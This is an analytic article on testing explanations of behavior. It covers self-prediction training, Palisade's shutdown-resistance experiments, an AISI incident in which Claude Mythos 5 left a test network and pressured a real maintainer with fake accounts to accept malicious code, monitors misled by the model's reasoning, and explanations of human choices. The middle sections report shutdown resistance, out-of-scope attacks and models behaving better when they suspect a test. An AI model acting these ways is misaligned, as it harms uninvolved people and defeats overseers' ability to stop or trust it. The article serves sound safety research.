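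The gain in accuracy, about 14 of 700 predictions, is small enough to be chance. The volunteers may have felt more confident partly because they were seeing the questions again, but their comments show that some explanations misled them. In one explanation, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that it would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of an explanation that persuades without informing.

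Explanations helped language models more than people, raising a weaker model's accuracy at the same task by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. But on the questions people had answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so a language model is a poor substitute for a human reader on this task.

These results are less encouraging than those of the 2026 study led by Mayne, in which self-explanations did help other models predict answers. Karvonen and colleagues also found no benefit from the explanations their two models gave before any special training. They suspect the difference comes from the tasks, since Mayne's group asked about decisions based on a few listed facts, while CHIVE looks for odd behavior in long, open-ended conversations.

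### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues then used CHIVE's results as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations, described an edit, asked whether the edit would change its behavior, and trained it to give the measured answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

They tested the models on a kind of problem that was not in the training data. A user described a personal dispute and added an opinion about who was at fault, and the model agreed. The question was whether the model would have given the same answer without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that the opinion had changed its answer. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false. Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations from outside, said so in 67% and 12%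 of these cases, respectively.

Training helped less on exam questions with hints. Qwen3-8B identified 83% of the hints that had changed its answer, but also wrongly flagged 53% of those that had not. The larger model almost never flagged a hint wrongly, but after training it still identified only 45% of the influential exam hints and 11% of the influential opinions. On new CHIVE claims, both trained models improved substantially and did about as well as Opus 4.8.

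This improvement might have come from introspection, meaning that the model used information about itself that outsiders lack. To check, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to predict both their own behavior and each other's, with the same amount of data. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The models apparently learned how the target tends to behave, which an outsider can learn too. Another group did find an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but in a narrower test using hints.

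Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger Qwen's accuracy at reporting whether a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller one's did not improve. On CHIVE's own cases, the new explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models worse at it. The trained models had learned to claim that specific edits would change their behavior, and they did so confidently even when they were wrong.

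## Motives attributed to misbehaving models

Most of the odd answers that CHIVE investigated were harmless, so a wrong explanation mattered little. When a model does something dangerous, people tend to attribute a motive to it, and that affects how they respond. A developer who thinks a model wants to survive may withdraw it, while one who thinks it made an honest mistake may only correct the test. Either explanation can be a just-so story. In two recent cases, one with an alarming story and the other with a reassuring one, researchers edited the prompt, much as CHIVE does, to see whether the model's behavior changed as the story predicted.

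### Models that prevented their own shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, had language models solve a series of simple math problems. Partway through, Palisade told the model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway, which it could do by disabling the script. In early tests, Palisade instructed the models to allow the shutdown, but OpenAI's o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100 runs, and codex-mini, a programming model, in 12 of 100.

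Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The rate of shutdown resistance varied greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt. The highest rate was 97%, even with an explicit instruction not to interfere.

Palisade's original test could not show whether a system disabled the shutdown script because it wanted to stay on or because it was only trying to finish the problems. Shutdown always came while problems remained, so either motive would lead the system to disable the script. Many people still took the early results as a sign of self-preservation.

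In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried to determine whether models resist shutdown to preserve themselves or because their instructions are ambiguous. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's environment and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. To test this explanation, they changed the prompt to say that complying with the shutdown took priority. Gemini stopped resisting, and so did OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini. They also asked the models to shut down immediately, with no task outstanding, and the models always complied.

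In their strongest forms, the explanations make different predictions about these two changes:

| Explanation | Prompt gives shutdown priority | No task outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| The model wants to survive | Still resists | Still resists |
| The model finishes tasks at any cost | Still resists | Complies |
| The model is unsure which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies |
| **Observed by Google DeepMind** | **Complied** | **Complied** |

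Weaker forms of self-preservation are harder to reject. A model with a slight tendency to keep itself running that any clear order overrides would have passed both tests.

Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the resistance either. One of Palisade's prompts told models to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", which is hard to misread. Palisade also tried adding that this instruction should take priority over any other. Clearer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed, which is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's result for o3. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. If unclear priorities were the only problem, models should have obeyed it more often in the system prompt.

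Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a survival drive. They agreed with Nanda that much of the resistance comes from something like a drive to complete tasks, and they named incomplete tasks as the cause in the title of their later paper. They added that nobody yet understands how training produces such a drive.

How far the finding extends remains in dispute. Staying switched on is useful for nearly any unfinished task, so models with different goals might all resist shutdown, a pattern that researchers call instrumental convergence. Palisade's results are good evidence that a particular task can give a model a reason to keep running. The broader claim that training leaves a model inclined to keep running whatever it is doing needs evidence from cases where no task is at stake, and in the one such test described here, the models complied with the shutdown.

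*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this supports the claim that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. It also argues that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The article also mentions imitation of human writing about protecting loved ones as a possible explanation. The behavior became more common when the models knew that other models were present, but all three explanations predict this, so it doesn't help in choosing among them.

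### A model that called real people simulated

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to see what models could do. Mythos 5 left the simulated network and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. This run was the worst case, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

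In its written reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", which could suggest that it mistook them for characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

Anthropic had been less cautious about three similar incidents in its own testing. In July it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote in September that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only basis was what Claude had said.

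### The replay

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the story for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced words, such as "personas", that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorized targets and that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 then resumed the task, while a program without internet access made up the responses to its actions.

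With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The samples are small, but the 95% intervals, about 86% to 100% and 3% to 31%, are far apart.

When the researchers stopped the task and asked about the attack directly, Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications on average before it usually answered that attacking would harm real people and was out of scope. This information about the people changed its answers but not its conduct, which a direct order did change in most runs. If the attack had rested on an honest mistake that accurate information could correct, the clarifications should have reduced it.

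The replay doesn't show that Mythos 5 knew in July that it was attacking a real person. The researchers could change the summary, but they couldn't directly change what the model believed. In some runs it kept saying the maintainer was simulated despite being told otherwise, and a model that disbelieved the summary might have behaved the same way. The replay was also a simulation, so a model that suspected this would have been right. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the responses to its actions were simulated in only 9% of runs, but written reasoning can be incomplete.

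Asking a model directly about an attack may not reveal what influenced the attack, because answering a question is different from carrying out an attack. The results also depended on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether a real person would be harmed, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they had said yes. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behavior was clear in just three models.

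Another limit is that the replay began after Mythos 5 had already created accounts and prepared its attack. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the findings on the incident, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), recognizing harm early reduced attacks, but attacks already under way almost never stopped. Clarifications at the start of the task might therefore have worked better.

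### Whether the reasoning was motivated

After casting doubt on one explanation for Mythos 5's behavior, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI proposed another. They suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that favors whatever conclusion would let it finish its task acceptably. They hypothesize that training rewarded this, but they had little information about the training.

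The main evidence is a list of 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it cited dates in 2026, although that was the actual year. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The invalid arguments all favored the same conclusion, and they became more frequent as the attack went on. Yet when another model judged what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 of these runs, it found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and evidence for a link in only one.

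The one-sidedness of the model's bad arguments is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it appears. The maintainer was real, so anyone arguing that the maintainer was simulated would have needed bad arguments, while good ones were available for the opposite conclusion. A habit of seeing tests everywhere would therefore produce the same pattern. Such a habit explains the increase over time less easily, but a model that has treated someone as a character for many steps may simply be staying consistent with its own earlier text. A better test would use simulated people and a task that the model could finish only if they were real. Motivated reasoning would lead the model to argue badly that the people were real, whereas a habit of seeing tests would lead it to argue as usual that they were not.

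Anthropic's September investigation came closer to using a control. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence, in isolation, from one of the earlier incidents involving that model. The copies were much more likely to take the evidence as a sign of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the task. But isolating the evidence removed both the task and the original prompt, which wrongly said that there was no internet access. Anthropic also examined the model's activations and found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state.

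Replays of that incident gave a result similar to AISI's. Making the real setting clearer had little effect on the model's actions, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it.

Another of Anthropic's cases shows how misleading a single run can be. An internal research model attacked outside systems and stopped immediately after realizing that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it continued attacking in most of the other runs, so it may have stopped by luck the first time, even though the transcript makes the realization look like the cause.

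Stories of this kind can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and reckless behavior. These monitors would have missed the earlier Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

### Why newer models behaved better

AISI also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios like the July test. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Anthropic's Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed to the lower rates, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognized a test.

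Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so both explanations fit the comparison. Anthropic has some experimental support for its view. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation, but the experiment did not test whether the newer models would attack when they did not suspect a test.

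### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AI systems scheme (secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

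The best-known anecdote is about Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language. On seeing a swan, she signed "water" and "bird". She might have been coining a compound word, or naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences. Nim's signing looked much more like language until Terrace's team went through videotapes of his conversations and found that his teachers had often signed first and that he frequently copied them. Terrace reported in 1979 that Nim had not learned to make sentences.

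The criticism applies to some AI studies more than others. Palisade ran experiments rather than relying on anecdotes, but the early ones lacked a condition in which shutdown would not interrupt a task. The term "shutdown resistance" also suggests a motive, although Palisade's definition requires only that the model answers further problems. AISI began its investigation with one striking transcript and prints several excerpts that it admits are cherry-picked for clarity, but it bases its main claims on repeated runs. The researchers, who work at the same institute as Summerfield and colleagues, also mostly write about what the model "stated" and avoid saying what it believed.

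AI researchers have less excuse for relying on anecdotes than the ape researchers did. The ape researchers couldn't return the chimpanzee Washoe to the same lake a hundred times with different birds on it, but AI researchers can restart a language model from the same summary as many times as their budget allows.

### Morgan's canon and its critics

Ape researchers already had a rule that might have restrained them. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. His dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head, which looked like understanding. But Morgan had watched Tony put his head through the railings in many places before happening to lift the latch, and then gradually waste less time on the wrong places.

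Critics of the rule, known as Morgan's canon, object that it treats wrongly crediting an animal with a capacity as a worse mistake than wrongly denying it one. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the habit of wrongly denying capacities "anthropodenial". He argued that when closely related species such as humans and chimpanzees act alike, similar mental processes are often the simpler explanation. This argument is hard to apply to language models, which share no ancestor with humans and learned to sound like them from human writing. A criticism by the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick is easier to apply. In 2008 he proposed replacing the canon with a rule that researchers should accept no explanation, simple or sophisticated, that goes beyond the evidence. Morgan's dog Tony is a good example for Fitzpatrick, since Morgan knew how Tony had learned and did not need the canon to choose an explanation.

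It is also unclear which explanation of a language model's behavior best fits the canon. "It thought the people were simulated" sounds modest because it makes the model innocent, but it attributes a sincere belief to the model, which is more than "Its training made it continue with tasks" does, even though the latter sounds worse. Applying the canon by choosing the least alarming explanation would have meant accepting the story that AISI's replay undermined.

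### Dangerous conduct without a known motive

A common argument is that dangerous conduct matters whatever its motive. An operator who cannot switch off a system has the same immediate problem whether the system is trying to survive or to complete a calculation. This is correct about containment, which works the same way for any motive. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence even when a model's output describes the situation as a simulation. AISI also tightened the security of its tests without waiting for an explanation.

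A lasting remedy for misbehavior depends on its cause. Clearer instructions would be enough if ambiguity were the only problem, but they would do little about a tendency to finish tasks regardless of the consequences.

The cause also affects what the model will do next. In AISI's 100 scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mainly described an attack as harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did attempt delivery in 7% of runs. These stated reasons could be just-so stories too. Rerunning the scenarios without the obstacles would show whether GPT-5.5 still held back, without relying on its stated reasons.

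## Language models as explanations of human decisions

People also give reasons for their choices that turn out to be just-so stories. This makes a model's explanation of someone's choice harder to check, because the obvious way to check it is to ask that person.

### Reasons people give for their choices

*Telling more than we can know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality and explained why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none of them mentioned its position. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied that position had mattered. Similarly, Qwen3-8B picked a TV show mainly when it was first on the list, but attributed the choice to the show's fame.

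Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics about introspection have misread the study because they are wrong about what introspection is supposed to report on. The effect also appears only in the totals, and some people would have picked the right-most pair anyway, so nobody can tell whose answers were wrong.

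*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to check individual answers. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). The figure rises to at most 26% if we count everyone who said later that they had noticed.

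Raters who did not know which faces had been swapped judged the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped faces to be equally emotional, detailed and confident. Some people cited features that only the swapped-in face had, so those reasons can't have led to their choice. But others described the face they had originally picked, so the reasons people give are not always invented.

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people asked to explain a choice judge which causes would be plausible, rather than recalling what caused it. Their best evidence is that observers who only read a description of an experiment gave much the same explanations as the participants. In a study of a job application, both groups were fairly accurate about what had influenced judgments of the applicant's intelligence, where common beliefs happen to be right. They were less accurate about other judgments, such as how much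 participants liked her.

A language model is trained on many human explanations, so it can do what those observers did. Suppose an explainer writes that a shopper chose the rightmost stockings because their knit was finer, and the shopper agrees. The explanation would be wrong, but it would get a perfect score for matching the shopper's own account.

### What Centaur predicts

Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by testing whether a model predicts what people do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes the largest such effort, a model called Centaur. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to predict people's choices in Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. Each record describes in text the instructions and what one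 participant saw, chose and received on every trial.

The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Their measure was the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores ln 2, or 0.69. Converting the averages back into probabilities makes them easier to compare:

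| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Cognitive models designed for particular kinds of experiment | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also did better than them when a familiar game featured magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a gambling task had three options instead of two. Its activations predicted participants' brain scans better than Llama's did.

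Binz and colleagues call Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition" but don't call it a theory, and they describe turning it into a unified theory of cognition as the next step. The psychologist Russ Poldrack told The New York Times, in *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, that Centaur could do all its tasks "just like a human subject". But according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

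### Taking the task away

Suppose a participant has pressed J eight times in a row. Anyone could guess that the next press will be J without knowing whether J means planting a tree or buying a lottery ticket. If Centaur uses this shortcut to predict choices, its success is little evidence of how people think about the task. Removing the task description from the prompt tests for this, much as an explanation-free baseline tests a neuron score.

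Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the specialized models even when the prompt contained no task. On other tasks, it did worse than they did once the earlier choices were missing. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, then altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best:

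| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialized models |
|---|---|
| The trials without the instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The trials, after an order to always answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the participant's choices | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. However, Centaur predicted significantly better with the full prompt on all four tasks, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

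The order to always answer J is a weaker test than it seems. Centaur had to predict participants who had never received that order, and the record showed which keys they had pressed. After a few trials, a good predictor should give that record more weight than the order. Removing the instructions also leaves plenty of information about the task, such as how leafy each tree was and how many points it earned.

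The version with only the choices is stronger evidence of a shortcut. But part of Centaur's advantage in that version may reflect a weakness of the specialized models. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody, while Centaur could adjust to each person's habits.

Before these tests, Binz had said that Centaur "needs to be externally validated", as Whalen reported in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*. Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's results when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* The article points out that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success on new tasks. A shortcut could still explain that success, because people who tend to repeat their choices probably do so in new experiments too. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved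 in either study, told Live Science that the wider research program "is not refuted", but that the burden of proof had shifted.

Later evidence favors Centaur's side of the argument. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data and removed parts of the prompt in stages. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

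retention = (ln k − score with the altered prompt) ÷ (ln k − score with the full prompt)

Here k is the number of options and the scores are negative log-likelihoods. A retention of 1 means that the model lost nothing, and 0 means that it did no better than guessing. The averages cover eight models and 27 experiments:

| Prompt | Retention |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without the instructions | 0.84 |
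| With placeholders, such as "a shape" or "some points", for what participants saw and received | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and a minimal list of options | −0.26 |

The models predicted almost as well without the instructions, as Liu and Ding had found, but they needed the details of each trial. Past choices alone were enough on the two trial-by-trial tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across tasks. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. The predictions hardly changed when the trials were independent but did change when each offer depended on the previous answer, so the models used the order only where it mattered.

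The negative scores probably exaggerate how much the models depended on the details. A model that only lacked information could still guess and score about zero. Scores below zero suggest that the placeholders also confused the models, which had never seen such prompts in training. Training new models on the altered prompts would be a fairer test of how well models can predict from past choices alone. Oh and Gobet's results come from their own models, so Centaur may rely more on the shortcut than those models do.

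### Three claims about a decision

Even if Centaur uses the details of the task exactly as people do, it does not provide an explanation that anyone can read. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three claims that researchers often run together:

- **Decision prediction** means that a model captures what people choose. The evidence is its accuracy on new choices.

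- **Rationale generation** means that a model writes coherent, psychologically sensible reasons. The evidence is what readers or experts think of them.

- **Decision explanation** means that the account identifies what produced or shaped the choice. The evidence has to connect the account to that cause and rule out weaker alternatives.

A system could achieve the first two by predicting a choice with a shortcut and then attaching a reason that sounds right. Wang therefore requires anyone who claims to have explained a decision to specify what the explanation is about, distinguish it from weaker alternatives, use evidence suited to that claim, and limit the conclusion to what they tested.

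### One refusal, three explanations

Wang discusses gambles as an example, and some invented numbers show how the requirements work. Ana refuses a gamble with a 60% chance of winning $100 and a 40% chance of losing $120. The gamble gains $12 on average (60 − 48), so she was not simply maximizing her average winnings. An explainer writes that she is loss-averse, but at least three explanations fit:

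- **Loss aversion:** losses count double for Ana. The gamble is worth 60 − 2 × 48 = −36, so she refuses.

- **Salience:** the largest amount on offer catches her attention and counts double, whether it is a gain or a loss. Here that is the $120 loss, so the gamble is again worth −36.

- **A simple rule:** she picks the option with the best worst outcome. Refusing costs her nothing, while the gamble could cost her $120.

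"Ana was worried about the risk" could mean any of these, so it fails the requirement to specify what the explanation is about. "Ana gives losses more weight than equal gains" is specific enough to test. The test has to be a choice on which the three explanations disagree, such as this one:

| Option | Worst outcome | Value if losses count double | Value if the largest amount counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
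| A: $10 for certain | **$10** | 10 | 10 |
| B: 50% chance of $40, otherwise nothing | $0 | **20** | 20 |
| C: 50% chance of winning $100, 50% chance of losing $60 | −$60 | −10 | **70** |

The simple rule predicts A, loss aversion predicts B and salience predicts C. Loss aversion and salience each need a weight above 1.25 to explain the refusal, and any such weight gives the same prediction here as a double weight.

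If Ana picks B, ordinary risk aversion is still possible, because a person who gets less and less benefit from each extra dollar might also choose it. Changing the description of the original gamble would help. The experimenter could give Ana $120 and then offer the gamble, or offer her a choice between $120 for certain and a 60% chance of $220. Either way, she ends up with $120 if she plays safe, and with $220 or nothing if she gambles. If she cares only about the final amount, she should make the same choice both times. If she is loss-averse, she should refuse the first version but may accept the second, which contains no losses and is worth $132 on average. (This assumes that she doesn't already think of the certain $120 as hers.)

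One baseline for comparison is a model given only the fact that Ana refused. It might also write "loss aversion", because psychology textbooks use the term for refusals like hers. If its explanations predicted people's new choices as well as the explainer's did, the explainer's accuracy would not be evidence that it had discovered anything about Ana in particular.

Even after a good result, the test would need repeating with the options in different positions, since the stockings study showed how much position can affect choices. The conclusion would then apply only to Ana's choices between small gambles, and would not explain why she bought insurance or changed jobs.

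### Training models to write reasons

In 2025, Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues trained language models to reason in writing about risky choices and then predict what people would choose, with rewards based on those predictions. According to Oh and Gobet, this work showed that the written reasoning affected the accuracy of the predictions. Wang considers such reasoning the strongest of the common kinds of evidence for an explanation, but not enough to establish one.

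Loss aversion, salience and the simple rule all correctly predict Ana's refusal, so a model would earn the same reward for writing any of them. Training on many choices like the one between A, B and C would reward them differently, but it would still not separate explanations that agree on all the training examples. Reasoning can also be faithful to how the model made its prediction but not to how Ana made her choice.

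### Prediction as a route to explanation

Some researchers regard prediction as a central goal of science and think an accurate model can be more useful than a less accurate theory, even if nobody understands how the model works. Wang agrees that such models are valuable and objects only to calling their predictions explanations. Oh and Gobet similarly say their own models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". They recommend using the models to estimate how much of people's behavior is predictable, so that researchers can see what a theory is missing.

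Binz and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain choices people had made in an earlier experiment. Participants had chosen between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. One of the model's explanations was that people counted the positive ratings and, if there was a tie, followed the most reliable expert.

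The researchers turned this two-step rule into a formula and compared it with other models on a score that penalizes both poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. The formula beat the three strategies from the original study but scored 181.7, far behind Centaur's 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula missed. In those choices, people had preferred a product that had fewer positive ratings but was approved by a more reliable expert. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting ratings and following the best expert. This new model scored 71.7.

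Testing a model-written explanation is much better than accepting it because it sounds right. Here, the test exposed a mistake in DeepSeek-R1's explanation, and Centaur helped the researchers find it. But they chose the new formula after seeing the exceptions, so its score would be more convincing if it came from new participants.

The formula may not support another conclusion Binz and colleagues drew, that people combine two simple rules rather than weighing up all the experts' ratings. Counting gives every expert a weight of 1, while their version of following the best expert uses weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If they averaged the two rules' scores equally, the weights would be 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. The combined rule would then also weigh all the ratings, like the strategy they rejected, which used weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. It might therefore fit better only because the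 original study chose the wrong weights.

More choices of the same kind could not show which explanation is right, because both would use the same formula and so make the same predictions. Wang suggests using measurements such as eye movements in cases like this. People who combine two rules might look at the best expert's ratings in a different order, or for longer, than people who weigh every rating in turn.

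## Written principles inferred from preference votes

Companies that train chatbots show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a model on the votes. They collect large numbers of votes, mostly without asking for reasons, so they may not know what their own data rewards. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model try to infer what such votes reward. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. The inverse method starts from the votes and produces the constitution. The list is much easier to read than thousands of votes, but its principles can fit the votes without being the reasons anyone had for them.

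### From votes to principles

The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads two answers and the vote, and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".

2. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.

3. For each training pair, a language model decides which answer each principle favors, or that the principle is not relevant.

4. The software discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of votes they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the best few, usually five.

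5. A language model, the judge, reads the finished constitution and predicts votes, preferably on new pairs.

The prompt in step 1 presupposes a reason for the choice. One version states that people were selecting bad answers, because this produces a wider range of principles. The later steps therefore have to reject false explanations, and they do reject some. Findeis and colleagues made 30 pairs of texts from three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The judge reproduced 87% of the choices with tested principles and 52% with untested ones.

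### Two principles that fit the same votes

Here are three invented votes:

| Prompt | Answer that won | Answer that lost |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get wine out of a shirt? | 90 words, four steps | 30 words, one step |
| Why is the sky blue? | 120 words, also explains red sunsets | 40 words, blue sky only |
| Should I rent or buy a home? | 200 words, six considerations | 70 words, two considerations |

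The model generates "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more thorough answer" from the first pair. Each principle correctly predicts all three votes, so both score 3 − 0 = 3. Testing them on new votes won't distinguish them if the longer answers are also the more thorough ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that they often are.

A fourth pair can separate thoroughness from length. The prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" One answer gives a single time and some history of breakfast in 150 words. The other gives times for soft, medium and hard eggs in 25 words. If the person votes for the short answer, thoroughness now scores 4 and length drops to 3 − 1 = 2.

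But "prefer the longer answer, unless the question is simple" also predicts all four votes correctly. To distinguish that principle from a preference for thoroughness, we would need a vote on a simple question with one long, thorough answer and one short, incomplete one.

Real lists of principles have similar gaps. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and finds strong preferences for both thoroughness and conciseness. People may hold both preferences, but unless the list specifies when each applies, it can explain a vote for either the longer or the shorter answer.

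### Discoverer, annotator and executor

When principles conflict, whoever applies the constitution has to decide which one counts more. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, therefore separate three roles:

- The **discoverer** proposes the principles.

- The **annotator** applies each principle to each pair and records a vote for one answer, or "not applicable".

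- The **executor** turns the constitution into a single prediction for each pair. It can be a language-model judge that reads the whole list, or a fixed rule such as a majority vote among the principles.

They used three datasets: AlpacaEval, which contains answers to instructions, Chatbot Arena, and PRISM, which contains conversations about values and controversial topics. On each they ran six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. Each constitution had 30 principles. These are the averages over the 18 combinations, on votes the discoverer had not seen:

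| Measure | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Votes the judge predicted correctly | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Votes the majority rule predicted correctly | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between judge and majority rule | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Agreement between models on which answer a principle favors | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| Agreement between models on whether a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |

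When both used the original principles, the judge and the majority rule disagreed on about 27% of pairs, so the written principles alone do not determine a prediction for those pairs. The averages also imply that both were right on only 49% of pairs and both wrong on 24%. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge fills gaps in the constitution with its own preferences. If so, the principles do not account for all of the judge's accuracy.

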